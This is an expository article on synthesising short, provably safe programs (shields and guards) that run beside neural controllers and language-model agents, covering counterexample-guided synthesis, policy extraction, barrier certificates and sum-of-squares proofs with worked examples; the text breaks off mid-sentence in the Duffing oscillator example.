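# Program synthesis of verifiable safeguards for neural networks and AI agents

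## What it means to put a synthesised program around a neural network

Program synthesis is the automatic search for a program that meets a stated requirement. One use is to make neural networks safer by finding a short program that can run beside a network and overrule it. Researchers then prove the properties they need about the short program, instead of trying to prove that the large network will never do anything dangerous. They first developed this approach for controllers of machines such as drones and cars. It now extends to AI agents, in which a language model picks actions such as editing a file or issuing a refund.

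Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, explain the method with an inverted pendulum, a rod that stands upright on a pivot and falls over unless something keeps correcting it. A neural network, trained by trial and error, reads the rod's angle and angular velocity a hundred times a second and issues a correction. Before each correction takes effect, a few lines of ordinary code predict the state it would put the rod in. If that state lies inside a region that Zhu and colleagues have proved safe, the correction goes through. Otherwise the code substitutes its own correction, a weighted sum of the angle and the velocity. In simulation, where any lean beyond 23° counted as a failure, the network alone failed 60 times in 1,000 runs and never failed with the code in place.

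The network in this example is a *neural policy*, a network that maps the state of a system to a control action. It is one kind of *learned component*, a neural network or language model whose behaviour comes from training rather than written rules. The code beside it is a *safeguard*, which is any program outside the learned component that can stop or replace its actions. A safeguard for a controller is a *shield*, and it replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. A safeguard for a language-model agent is a *guard*, and it allows or refuses a proposed action, typically a call to a software tool. An *intervention* occurs each time a safeguard overrides the learned component.

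Any proof about a safeguard also requires a *specification*, which is a formal statement of what must never happen, and an *environment model*, which is the equations or rules for how the system responds to an action. Every proof is relative to the environment model.

### The set-up in symbols

Write s for the state of the system, a list of numbers, and a for the action. For the pendulum, s holds the angle η and the angular velocity ω. The environment model is a function f that gives the rate at which the state changes under a given action. A digital controller acts at fixed intervals of length t and holds its action constant in between, so Zhu and colleagues approximate one step of the system by Euler's method:

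s' = s + f(s, a)·t

Here s' is the next state, and the neural policy π supplies the action, a = π(s). Repeating the step from a starting state produces a trajectory, which can be infinite.

S₀ is the set of states in which the system may start, and Sᵤ is the set of unsafe states. In the basic pendulum task, S₀ contains every state in which η is within 20 degrees of zero and ω is within 20 degrees per second of zero, and Sᵤ contains every state in which either of them reaches 90. The system is safe if no trajectory that starts in S₀ enters Sᵤ, however long it runs. To account for disturbances such as gusts and bumps, Zhu and colleagues can add a term d to the rate of change, and the proof must then hold for every value of d within stated bounds.

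The proved-safe region in the example is an *inductive invariant*, a set of states that contains all of S₀, contains nothing from Sᵤ, and that the system cannot leave while the short program is in control. The last condition only has to be checked for single steps, because if no single step leads out of the set, no sequence of steps does. A finite calculation can therefore give a guarantee with no time limit. The usual tool for finding such a set is a barrier certificate, a function whose sign separates the reachable states from the unsafe ones.

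The environment of a language-model agent is seldom modelled by a differential equation. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, treats an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions from its tools, each paired with the state just before it. A specification then rules out certain sequences, such as any in which the agent reads data before authenticating. The environment model is then just a set of rules about what each tool does.

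### Why the proof is about the program and not the network

Many researchers have tried the more direct approach of proving properties of the network itself. The common method starts with a set that contains every starting state, computes a set certain to contain every state one step later, and repeats. The calculation rounds outwards to be safe, so each set is somewhat too large, and the excess carries into the next step. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) says verifiers of this kind cannot offer guarantees over unlimited time because these errors compound. Zhu and colleagues had encountered the same problem in 2019, when they found the best network verifiers of the day ineffective for a controller with complex dynamics and no time limit.

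The tools have improved a good deal since, but their limits are still easy to reach. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, call scalability "the central obstacle" and test a new verifier on twelve standard problems, none with more than 12 state variables or 50 time steps. The specification holds in eight of the twelve, and the verifier certified six of those. The other two were a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft, and none of the five rival tools certified either. The docking problem has only four state variables, so size alone does not explain the difficulty.

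Safety is harder to guarantee during training. Anderson (2023), in *Neurosymbolic Approaches to Safe Machine Learning*, points out that a system that learns by acting in the world gathers its data with a long series of networks, a new one after each update. Safety during training therefore requires a guarantee for every network in the series.

Still, some neural controllers can now be verified over unlimited time. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to check barrier conditions directly on systems with neural controllers. A barrier condition compares a state with its successor, so the verifier needs to bound only one step. It divides the state space into boxes, computes a guaranteed bound on each, and splits any box whose bound is too loose to decide the question, handling tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics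 processor. Sirman and colleagues use a similar reduction for a network that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin, which can damage the kidneys if too much builds up in the blood. They prove by induction over the doses that the concentration always stays below the limit, provided that each new dose, at its peak, adds no more than the room left under the limit. This condition is a simple linear property of the network, which an automatic verifier can check. The network has five inputs and one output, and the proof depended on finding a property that simple.

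Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) observe in *Shield Synthesis* that a designer often has to use a component bought from someone else, without access to its source code. A shield built from the specification alone works with any such component and keeps working when the supplier changes the design. The same holds for a network after retraining, or for a language model that its owner offers only as a service. This independence seems a stronger reason to use a shield today than the difficulty of verifying large networks, because better verifiers may reduce that difficulty but will still require access to the network.

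[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "Independence is the stronger reason today: better verifiers may keep chipping away at the problem of scale, but they still need to see the network."]

Zhu and colleagues stress that a proof about the short program does not carry over to the network, which may behave in ways the program never would. The guarantee applies to the network and program together, and only while the program checks every action at runtime.

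### How a machine finds a program

*Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, by Alur, Bodik and colleagues, defines a general search problem in which the user supplies a logical formula that the program must satisfy for all inputs and a grammar that limits which programs the search may consider. One example is to find a function of two whole numbers such that f(x, y) = f(y, x) and f(x, y) ≥ x. If the grammar allows only sums of x, y and constants, no such function exists. Symmetry forces x and y to carry the same weight, so setting y = −x leaves a constant, and no constant is at least as large as every x. If the grammar also allows "if" statements, the program can return whichever number is larger. The choice of grammar can therefore determine whether the search contains a safe program.

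A *sketch*, a program template with blanks, is a convenient way to impose such limits. *Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) gives a minimal example, y = x * ??, where y must equal x + x. The search has to replace the question marks with a number.

It does so by *counterexample-guided synthesis*, or CEGIS, a loop between a searcher and a checker. Suppose the loop starts with the single input x = 0. Any number fits, so the searcher might propose 5. The checker looks for an input on which 5 fails and finds x = 1, where the program outputs 5 instead of the required 2. The searcher must now satisfy both inputs, so it proposes 2, and the checker finds no input on which 2 fails. The method relies on the assumption that a few difficult inputs are usually enough to determine the answer. Given a sketch of the AES cipher, Solar-Lezama's tool filled in more than 1,024 constants after trying only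 600 candidates.

The checker is often an *SMT solver*, a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers and other data can be satisfied. The solver checks whether any input makes the candidate fail. It either finds such an input, which goes back to the searcher, or proves that none exists.

A proof of safety covers every starting state in S₀ and every later step of the model, which a clean test record does not. Seven of the fifteen networks that Zhu and colleagues trained broke no safety rule in 1,000 simulated runs each. That is encouraging, but each run lasted only 50 seconds (5,000 steps of 0.01 seconds), and the tests don't show what happens later or from starting states that weren't tried. Some guarantees fall in between, such as that of Solar-Lezama's tool, which holds only for inputs up to a chosen size. A failed proof is weak evidence of danger, because the checker may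 have been too coarse to prove safety even if the system is safe.

### Where the idea came from

Lecture slides from the University of Washington trace CEGIS to a 2006 conference paper by Solar-Lezama and colleagues, who wanted to help programmers with small, intricate routines. Shields came separately from hardware design. Bloem and colleagues considered a traffic-light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. They assumed the controller was too complex to verify and built a shield from a few rules in temporal logic, a notation for describing what may happen over time. One rule forbids green in both directions at once, and another requires red everywhere when an emergency vehicle approaches. The shield needs two lines of logic to enforce these two rules. The highway gets green if the controller outputs green for it and no emergency vehicle is near. The farm road gets green under the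 same conditions, unless the controller has also output green for the highway.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, applied shields to systems that learn by trial and error. Their shield must keep the system out of every state where it is already too late to avoid harm, such as a car moving too fast to stop before a cliff. They compute those states by solving a game between the system and its environment on a simplified, finite-state model. Zhu and colleagues objected that for continuous systems such models tend to be either too coarse to be useful or too large to analyse. In 2019 they combined the two lines of work, using a sketch and a CEGIS loop to find a program and an invariant that cover infinitely many states. Since 2025 researchers have also used language models to write guards for tool-using agents, where the rules usually begin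 as ordinary prose.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"Verified safe" can mean that the program meets its specification, that the environment model matches the world, or that the specification describes what people want. A proof establishes only the first of these, and only for the environment as modelled.

Whether the model matches the world has to be checked by measurement. Zhu and colleagues replace the non-polynomial terms in the pendulum's equations with polynomial approximations, and they acknowledge that Euler's method can be poor when the dynamics are highly nonlinear. They also assume that fitting a normal distribution to data can give tight bounds on the disturbance. A normal distribution has no upper limit, so someone has to decide how rare a disturbance must be before the bounds exclude it. The vancomycin proof treats the body as a single well-mixed volume to keep the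 mathematics manageable, although more accurate models exist. If a patient's body differs enough from this model, the patient may come to harm even though the theorem is still true.

A specification can be flawed even when the model is perfect. A traffic light stuck on red in every direction would satisfy all of Bloem and colleagues' safety rules, which is why they separately require the shield to change as little as possible. The vancomycin specification forbids only overdoses, so a controller that never gave the drug would satisfy it and leave the infection untreated.

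For language-model agents, the least reliable step is probably translating a written policy into logic, which is increasingly done by another language model. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from plain language into a formal language for planning problems kept the intended meaning. Many of the faulty translations were well-formed, so a checker would accept them and could then prove the wrong property.

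## Searching for a simple program that imitates the network

Zhu and colleagues began the pendulum's short program as a sketch with two blanks, the weights on the angle and the angular velocity, and left a search to fill them:

P(η, ω) = θ₁η + θ₂ω

For a larger system, the sketch has one weight per state variable, plus a constant. Such a formula cannot do everything a network does. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a robot under linear control could stand up but never learned to walk efficiently. They guessed that staying safe is more like standing than walking, so a formula too simple to do the whole job well might still keep the system safe.

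### The search step by step

Both weights start at zero. The search runs the current program in the simulated environment, with the program and not the network in control, and records the states it passes through. For each state s it also computes π(s), the action the network would have taken there, and gives the program a score:

d(s) = −(P(s) − π(s))² if s is safe

d(s) = −MAX if s is in Sᵤ

MAX is a large constant. The aim is to find the weights that maximise the expected sum of d(s) along a trajectory. A program that copies the network perfectly and never reaches an unsafe state scores zero, and every other program scores less.

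It matters that the program is in control while the search collects states, because a good network keeps the rod nearly upright and its own runs contain few examples of what to do when the rod leans badly. Early versions of the program control the rod poorly, so they get into those states. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with programs that drive a simulated racing car. When their search learned only from the network's own laps, twelve hours was not enough to find a program that could complete the race on either of two tracks. Once a program strayed from the network's path, it was in situations that the data did not cover.

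The next step is to improve the weights. Changing a weight changes both the program's actions and the states it visits, so the slope of the total score is awkward to calculate exactly. Zhu and colleagues estimate it by trial. They draw a random direction δ, with one normally distributed number for each weight, and run two slightly different programs, one with weights θ + νδ and the other with θ − νδ, where ν is small. If D₊ and D₋ are the total scores of the two, the update is

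θ ← θ + α · [(D₊ − D₋)/ν] · δ

where α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The weights move towards whichever program scored better, and they move further when the gap is larger.

Suppose, for example, that the first δ is (−1, −0.5) and ν is 0.1. The two programs are then −0.1η − 0.05ω, which pushes a leaning rod gently back, and 0.1η + 0.05ω, which pushes it further over. A competent network also pushes the rod back, so the first program scores higher and both weights become negative. The search repeats this with new random directions until the weights settle. For the basic pendulum task it found

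P(η, ω) = −12.05η − 5.87ω

A rod that leans right and is still moving right gets a strong push to the left. The two terms cancel when ω is about −2.05η, where the rod is returning at roughly twice its angle per second. If it returns any faster, the program brakes it.

The penalty steers the search away from programs that fail in simulation, but a separate step has to prove that the program is safe. If the proof fails, the search runs again with a smaller region of starting states. The penalty can also make the program imitate the network less closely. On the hardest of their 15 benchmarks, an oscillator with 18 variables, Zhu and colleagues found that about a quarter of the shield's interventions had not prevented an unsafe decision. They attribute this to the penalty, because the network made so many unsafe decisions there that the search favored safety over similarity to the network.

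### Why use a network as the teacher

The linear program has only two weights, so Zhu and colleagues tried adjusting them directly, without a network to imitate. They required the program to keep the pendulum upright and to limit its correction to between −1 and 1, as a low-power device might need. They trained it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a controller by trial and error to raise a numerical reward, and also by random search. Many experiments with different learning rates and rewards all failed to produce a program that met the restriction, which they attributed to overfitting. Neural networks responded much better to the same kind of training, and with a trained network to imitate, the search quickly found a linear program that met both conditions.

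Verma and colleagues explain that a reward adds up over a long run, so a small change to a program can alter it erratically. Distance from the network's action is a simpler target because the search can measure it separately in each situation. Their racing results fit this explanation. On the easier track, the search found a program that lapped in 2 minutes 7 seconds without the network as a teacher and one that lapped in 1 minute 2 seconds with it, while the network took 54 seconds. On the harder track, the search found nothing in twelve hours without the teacher. With the teacher, it found a program that lapped in 2 minutes 39 seconds, still much slower than the network's 1 minute 50 seconds.

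Zhu and colleagues also expect a program modelled on the network to interrupt it less. The link is indirect, because their shield checks the next state and not how much the program's action differs from the network's. But a program that behaves like the network should tend to have a proved region that covers the states the network often visits.

The teacher does not have to be a network. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) describes a method that extracts simple programs for swinging up a pendulum. The programs perform almost as well as their teacher, whether the teacher is a network or a hand-written controller.

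A program that imitates a teacher inherits the teacher's faults. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, trained a network to balance a pole on a cart and then trained a program to imitate it. Both earned a perfect reward, but the reward required only that the pole not fall below a certain height. When Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that the system would settle at the upright position, neither controller had this property. They had to switch to a different teacher, a classical control algorithm that calculates its actions from the equations of motion, and were able to prove the property for the program that imitated it.

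### Decision trees, and which mistakes to count

Bastani and colleagues extract programs in the form of decision trees. Each branching point compares one state variable with a threshold, and each leaf gives an action. In each round of their algorithm, VIPER, the current tree controls the system (the network does in the first round), and the network supplies the action it would have taken in each state. VIPER adds these examples to the earlier ones and uses a standard tree-fitting algorithm to build the next tree. At the end, it keeps the tree that performed best.

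Unlike earlier imitation methods, VIPER has a way of deciding which examples matter. Bastani and colleagues show why this is needed with the example of a corridor. The teacher walks left and, one step before the end, turns down through a side exit to collect the full reward. One pupil copies the teacher everywhere except at the exit, so it walks past and gets nothing. Another pupil disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere, walks right, and collects a reward at the far end that is almost as large. A search for the pupil with the fewest mistakes would choose the first, even though the second earns far more reward.

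VIPER therefore gives each state a weight:

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following the teacher afterwards, and V(s) is the expected total from following the teacher throughout. The weight is therefore the expected reward lost by taking the worst action in that state. VIPER picks its training examples with probability proportional to this weight, so the tree uses its branches mainly for states where a mistake would lose a lot of reward.

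For the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that scored a perfect 21, while the older method DAGGER, which treats all mistakes alike, needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees still do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. The trees also grow quickly as tasks get harder, and can become too large to count as short programs. Three nodes were enough to keep a pole up on a moving cart, but a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah took 9,757.

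Imitation can also introduce faults that the network did not have. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified Pong. The tree played perfectly in test games, but an SMT solver found a way for it to lose. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle oscillated and could miss it. The network handled that case correctly, although it may have had other faults that they had no means of finding. After they added one branch by hand, the solver proved that the tree never loses.

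### Programs that remember

The programs described so far use only the current state. Verma and colleagues designed a small language whose programs can also read past observations. One operation, peek, fetches an earlier sensor reading, and another, fold, combines several of them, for example into a sum. The full language was too large to search without a sketch. Twelve hours of searching that way found no program that completed the race on either track.

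The sketch they wrote for the racing car draws on the PID controller, a formula that engineers have long used to hold a quantity at a target:

action = c₁ · (current error) + c₂ · (sum of recent errors) + c₃ · (latest change in error)

The car may switch between several such controllers, so the search has to find both the constants and the conditions for switching. The search lists templates similar to the current program, shortest first, and fits their constants by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of past trials to choose the next one. It keeps the program whose actions are closest to the network's, runs that program for a lap, adds the new situations to its data and starts again, until the reward stops improving. The network never changes, whereas a later method, PROPEL, trains the network and the program together.

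The program it found for acceleration uses only two of the car's 29 sensors, engine speed and position on the track. Switching with "if" statements mattered little. When the sketch didn't allow it, the lap time rose by 0.04 seconds on the easier track and by about six seconds on the harder one. Most of the benefit seems to have come from a person knowing that PID control was the right approach.

### Starting from control theory instead

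Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, do not use the network as the teacher. They reason that a network that needs a shield is not known to be safe, so a program that imitates it may copy its unsafe behaviour. Their system, Aegis, also searches for the weights of a linear formula, but takes its starting point from control theory.

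Aegis first builds a linear model of the environment. It nudges each state variable and each command slightly up and down and measures the response, which gives a rate of change of the form As + Bc, where s is the state, c is the command and A and B are matrices of constants. It then applies a textbook method, the linear-quadratic regulator or LQR, which finds the controller with the lowest total cost

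J = Σ (sᵀQs + cᵀRc)

The first term penalizes distance from the target state, and the second penalizes strong commands. A person chooses the matrices Q and R to set how much each term matters. For a linear model, the best controller is a weighted sum of the state variables, so Aegis can calculate the weights without trial and error.

The cost function does not account for unsafe states, so Aegis computes the set of starting states from which this controller would keep the modelled system within its safety limits forever. Any permitted starting state outside that set is a counterexample. Aegis simulates the system from a counterexample with the weights a little higher and a little lower, then moves them in the direction that earns more reward. It recomputes the set and repeats the process until no counterexamples remain.

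In the pendulum example that Shi and colleagues work through, LQR gives −1.90175η + 0.99975ω. A start at 20° and 20° per second is a counterexample, and after several refinements the formula is −1.91257η + 0.98893ω. Both weights have fallen by the same amount, about 0.0108, which suggests that Aegis shifts all the weights together, whereas Zhu and colleagues draw a separate random step for each. (The second weight is positive because the linear model in this example has the angle changing at a rate of 1.9027η − ω + c. In a real pendulum that rate is simply ω, so the example is better as an illustration of the procedure than as physics.)

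This small adjustment makes Aegis safer. Across eight control systems, a version that kept the original LQR weights had an average of 43 unsafe runs in 1,000, while the full version had none. Zhu and colleagues had also seen LQR controllers regularly break safety rules.

Aegis refines its weights on reward, a method that failed for Zhu and colleagues, but it starts from a working controller supplied by LQR, so the search only has to correct it. Aegis relies on the system being close to linear where it operates and on the reward penalising danger, which Shi and colleagues assume it does. Bastani and colleagues' cart shows how a reward can omit a property that someone later wants to prove. In that case, refining on the reward would be no better than copying a network trained on it.

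### Letting a language model write the sketch

In all of these searches a person decides what form the program will take. Since 2025 several groups have had a language model decide this instead. Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*, show a model two of the best programs so far and ask for a better one. Language models tend to write sensible code with badly chosen numbers, so a program built on a good idea can score poorly and be discarded. Bosio and colleagues therefore replace every number in the code with a blank, then fill the blanks using 100 rounds of a simple evolutionary search. This raised the reward on all five tasks, for example from 533 to 591 for a pendulum and from 33.8 to 152.5 for a simulated four-legged robot.

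Their pendulum starts from a hanging position with a motor too weak to lift it directly, so it has to swing back and forth to build up energy. The program they found has two cases. If the rod is more than about 28° from upright, it applies full force in the direction the rod is already moving. Otherwise it applies 9.437 sin(x) − 2.746ω, where x is the angle and ω is the angular velocity. No single weighted sum could replace both cases, because the first pushes with the motion and the second includes a term that pushes against it.

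The method can also produce code that looks more meaningful than it is. In the program for catching a ball in a cup, an "if" statement tests whether an absolute distance is greater than −12.071, which is always true because an absolute distance can't be negative.

*Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) divides the work similarly for simulated robots, but without a neural teacher. A language model writes short formulas for quantities that might be useful, such as body posture or a regular rhythm, and a random search closely related to that of Zhu and colleagues finds the weights that turn them into motor commands. The half-cheetah runs 212 metres in 1,000 steps. The humanoid ends up 0.44 metres behind where it started but still earns a return of 473, because most of its reward is for not falling over.

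For video games, Ahmed and colleagues have the model rewrite the whole program after each game. None of the programs crashed, but 72% of the 360 games scored below the best result so far in the same run, so keeping the best version rather than the latest is important.

Others have tried variations on the same loop. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives the model visual evidence of how a controller fails, and the resulting programs match a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm on two tasks. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) compares three ways of prompting a model to improve a program that lands a simulated spacecraft. *Program Distillation* (2026) freezes the finished program, which then runs without a language model.

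These results weaken the case that a search needs a neural teacher to find a competent program. They are weaker evidence about safe programs, because these searches maximise a score and have no separate set of states that the program must never enter. The searches produce a controller, which someone would still have to prove safe before using it as a shield. Bosio and colleagues let the user write the scoring function, so it could in principle include the distance from a network and the penalty that Zhu and colleagues use. *BarrierBench* (2025) comes closest to joining the two lines of work. In it, a language model proposes a barrier certificate, in some cases together with a controller, an SMT solver checks the proposal, and any failures are added to the next prompt.

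### What the programs can express, and what people supply

| Search | Form of the program | What the form leaves out | What a person supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Weighted sums, with branches added when a proof fails | Memory; curved responses within a branch | Sketch, equations of motion, starting and unsafe states, trained network |
| Bastani and colleagues | Decision tree with a fixed action or a weighted sum at each leaf | Memory; slanted boundaries, except as many small steps | State variables, trained network and its estimates of future reward |
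| Verma and colleagues | Switching between PID controllers that use the last five readings | Anything that is not PID control | Sketch, target values, reward, trained network |
| Shi and colleagues | One weighted sum | Memory; different rules for different regions | Q and R, reward, safety limits |
| Bosio and colleagues | Short Python function of the current observation | Memory | Task description, starter code, scoring function |
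| Ahmed and colleagues (robots) | Weighted sum of formulas written by a language model | Memory, apart from the time elapsed | Named state variables, reward |

Zhu and colleagues used linear sketches for all 15 benchmarks, although their language also allows polynomials. Their results support the guess about standing and walking. They found a provably safe program for every benchmark, but each program alone took longer to bring the system to a steady state than the network with its shield. For a self-driving car, the program took 514 steps and the shielded network took 146.

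A richer form can recover some of that performance but may be harder to verify. The program that Bosio and colleagues found for one four-legged robot adds normally distributed noise to every action. This noise has no upper limit, so anyone writing a proof that covers every possible action would first have to cap it.

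## Proving that the program keeps the system safe

The proof of safety uses an inductive invariant, which Zhu and colleagues call φ. It must contain every starting state and no unsafe state, and any step the system takes under the program from a state in φ must end in φ.

A set that the system cannot leave is usually hard to find. The set of all safe states rarely works. In the basic pendulum task, a rod that leans at 89° and is falling at 89° per second is still within the limits, but it will pass 90° within 0.02 seconds, before any moderate correction can stop it. An invariant must exclude such states and still contain all of S₀.

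### Barrier certificates

Zhu and colleagues describe φ with a polynomial E, and φ is the set of states where E(s) ≤ 0. The polynomial is a barrier certificate if it meets these conditions:

E(s) > 0 for every s in Sᵤ

E(s) ≤ 0 for every s in S₀

E(s') − E(s) ≤ 0 for every step from s to s' under the program

When the system starts in S₀, E is at most zero. No step can raise E, so it stays at most zero. E is positive in every unsafe state, so the system never reaches one.

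An invariant only requires E to stay at or below zero, but Zhu and colleagues require that it never rise from one step to the next. This stricter condition makes certificates easier to search for. If two polynomials meet all three conditions, so does any weighted average of them. The valid certificates therefore form a convex set, which solvers can search efficiently.

Every safe system has a certificate. Let E be −1 on every state reachable from S₀ and +1 on every other state. This E meets all three conditions, because a system in a reachable state can only move to another reachable state. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) describes the existence of a barrier certificate as necessary and sufficient for safety. But writing down this E requires already knowing which states are reachable, and E need not resemble a polynomial. *Sufficient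 and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) gives a more useful result for systems with random disturbances over a limited time. It proves that, under some regularity conditions, a polynomial certificate exists whenever such a system is safe with a margin. The theorem gives no bound on the degree required.

### Finding the coefficients

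The user chooses a maximum degree, and the sketch of E then includes every product of powers of the state variables up to that degree. For the pendulum and degree 4, it begins

E = c₀η⁴ + c₁η³ω + c₂η²ω² + c₃ηω³ + c₄ω⁴ + c₅η³ + …

and has 15 unknown coefficients. Each condition on E covers infinitely many states, so a solver cannot check them one at a time. Instead it looks for a way to rewrite each inequality that makes its sign obvious. The method is called sum-of-squares programming, because a sum of squared polynomials can never be negative.

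A system with one variable shows how this works. Suppose x halves at every step, the starting states are those with x² ≤ 1, and the unsafe states are those with x² ≥ 4. Then E = x² − 2 is a barrier certificate, and three identities prove it:

E(x) − E(x') = ¾x²

−E(x) = 1 + (1 − x²)

E(x) = 2 + (x² − 4)

The first right-hand side is a square, so E never rises. In a starting state, 1 − x² is at least zero, so E is at most −1. In an unsafe state, x² − 4 is at least zero, so E is at least 2.

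In larger problems the bracketed terms may also have multipliers, which must themselves be sums of squares. The solver has to find the coefficients of E and of the multipliers together. Both sides of each identity must have the same coefficients, which gives linear equations. A polynomial is a sum of squares if it corresponds to a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. For example, 2x² + 2xy + y² corresponds to the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), which has no negative eigenvalues, and the polynomial equals x² + (x + y)². Finding matrices with no negative eigenvalues that satisfy linear equations is a standard problem called a semidefinite program, and good solvers exist for it.

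The method relies on Putinar's Positivstellensatz, which Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2026) cite in *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting*. Under this theorem, an identity of this kind exists for any polynomial that is strictly positive on a bounded region described by polynomial inequalities, provided the region meets a technical condition. The theorem does not limit the degree of the multipliers, but a solver has to, so a certificate may exist even if the solver finds none.

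The equations stay linear only because Zhu and colleagues choose a program before they search for E. Chaubey and colleagues search for the barrier and a controller together, and they require only that the system not cross the region's boundary outwards. This weaker condition accepts more certificates, but the unknown coefficients now multiply each other, so the problem is no longer convex. They therefore fix one group of unknowns, solve for the others, and then swap the two groups.

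### Choosing the degree

A polynomial of higher degree can describe a more complicated region, but it has more coefficients to find. Zhu and colleagues tried three degrees on three systems, with a limit of two hours. The table gives the verification time and, in brackets, the number of coefficients in E.

| System | State variables | Degree 2 | Degree 4 | Degree 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | None found (6) | 22.6 s (15) | 23.6 s (45) |
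| Self-driving car | 4 | None found (15) | 24 s (70) | 25.1 s (495) |
| Eight-car platoon | 16 | 172.9 s (153) | 540.2 s (4,845) | None found (735,471) |

Degree 2 was too simple for the two small systems, and raising the degree from 4 to 8 added almost no verification time. For the platoon, degree 2 was enough and degree 8 was infeasible. Zhu and colleagues used degree 4 for their main experiments. A higher degree tends to make the shield more permissive but slower to evaluate at run time.

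Shi and colleagues also tried the method with degree 1 and found no safe shield. In most of these tasks none could exist, because a linear E divides the states with a single flat boundary and counts everything on one side as safe. In a task where a rod can fall to the left or to the right, one such boundary cannot rule out both falls.

E does not have to be a polynomial. The box-splitting verifier that Li and colleagues describe can check barrier inequalities of other forms, and some researchers use a neural network as the certificate. A neural certificate is difficult to verify over every state. Chaubey and colleagues cite a test in which FOSSIL 2.0, a tool that searches for neural certificates, ran for 10,000 seconds on each of two robot models without finishing.

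### When the proof fails

In ordinary counterexample-guided synthesis, the checker returns an input on which the program goes wrong. A failed search for a barrier certificate returns nothing of the kind. Zhu and colleagues therefore use a different sort of counterexample, a starting state from which they have not yet proved any program safe. Their loop runs as follows:

1. Pick a starting state that no invariant covers yet.
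2. Draw a box around it, at first large enough to take in all of S₀.
3. Search for a program that imitates the network from the starting states in the box, and try to prove it safe.
4. If the proof fails, halve the radius of the box and repeat step 3.
5. If the proof succeeds, store the program with its invariant and return to step 1. Stop when an SMT solver confirms that the invariants together contain all of S₀.

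An invariant usually extends well beyond the box it was built for, so a few invariants may be enough. The resulting program has branches. It runs P₁ if the state is in φ₁, otherwise P₂ if the state is in φ₂, and so on.

Programs with separate proofs remain safe when the system switches between them because of the order of the branches. P₁ keeps the system in φ₁ permanently. P₂ keeps it in φ₂, and if the system enters φ₁, P₁ runs from then on. Each switch leads to an earlier branch, so the program cannot switch back and forth forever.

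The loop is sound, meaning that any program it returns is safe in the environment model, because every branch has its own proof and the loop ends only when the branches cover every starting state. However, the loop may never end, because the box can shrink without limit and any number of starting states may need their own program. For example, the loop would not end if the system were bound to fail from a particular starting state under every program the sketch allows.

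In practice, the loop ended on all 15 of Zhu and colleagues' benchmarks. One program was enough for 11 of them, and no benchmark needed more than four. The pendulum with the 23° limit needed three, and finding and proving them took 1,107 seconds, compared with 962 seconds to train the network.

### The Duffing oscillator in numbers

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the loop with the Duffing oscillator, which behaves like a weight on a spring that stiffens as it stretches. With position x, velocity y and control action a, its equations are

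ẋ = y

ẏ = −0.6y − x − x³ + a

where a dot marks a rate of change. The system starts with x between −2.5 and 2.5 and y between −2 and 2. It is unsafe if either variable leaves the range from −5 to 5. The sketch for the program is θ₁x + θ₂y, and the invariant has degree 4.

The loop happens to pick the starting state (−0.46, −0.36). It fails to prove a program for all of S₀, shrinks the box, and then succeeds with

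P₁ = 0.39x − 1.41y

φ₁: 20.9x⁴ + 2.9x³y + 1.4x²y² + 0.4xy³ + 29.6x³ + 20.1x²y + 11.3xy² + 1.6y³ + 25.2x² + 39.2xy + 53.7y² − 680 ≤ 0

The program works mainly as a brake. Its position term pushes slightly outwards, but the spring pulls back harder.

The next starting state is (2.249, 2). There the left-hand side of φ₁ comes to about +1,129, far above zero, so φ₁ does not cover it. The loop looks for another program and finds

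P₂ = 0.88x − 2.34y

φ₂: 12.8x⁴ + 0.9x³y − 0.2x²y² − 5.9x³ − 1.5xy² − 0.3y³ + 2.2x² + 4.7xy + 40.4y² − 619 ≤ 0

At (2.249, 2) the left-hand side of φ₂ is about −164, so φ₂ covers this state. The two invariants together contain all of S₀, so the loop stops. Of the four corners of S₀, φ₁ covers only the two at x = −2.5 and φ₂ only the two at x = 2.5. At (−2.5, −2) the left-hand side of φ₁ is only about −1. Rounding in the printed coefficients could change this value by more than 1, so the SMT solver's check on the full coefficients is needed to confirm that φ₁ covers this corner.

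Zhu and colleagues write that neither program ensures safety from every starting state by itself. This is true of the two invariants, but P₂ is better than its invariant suggests. With P₂ in control, the quantity

V = 0.06x² + 0.25x⁴ + 0.5y²

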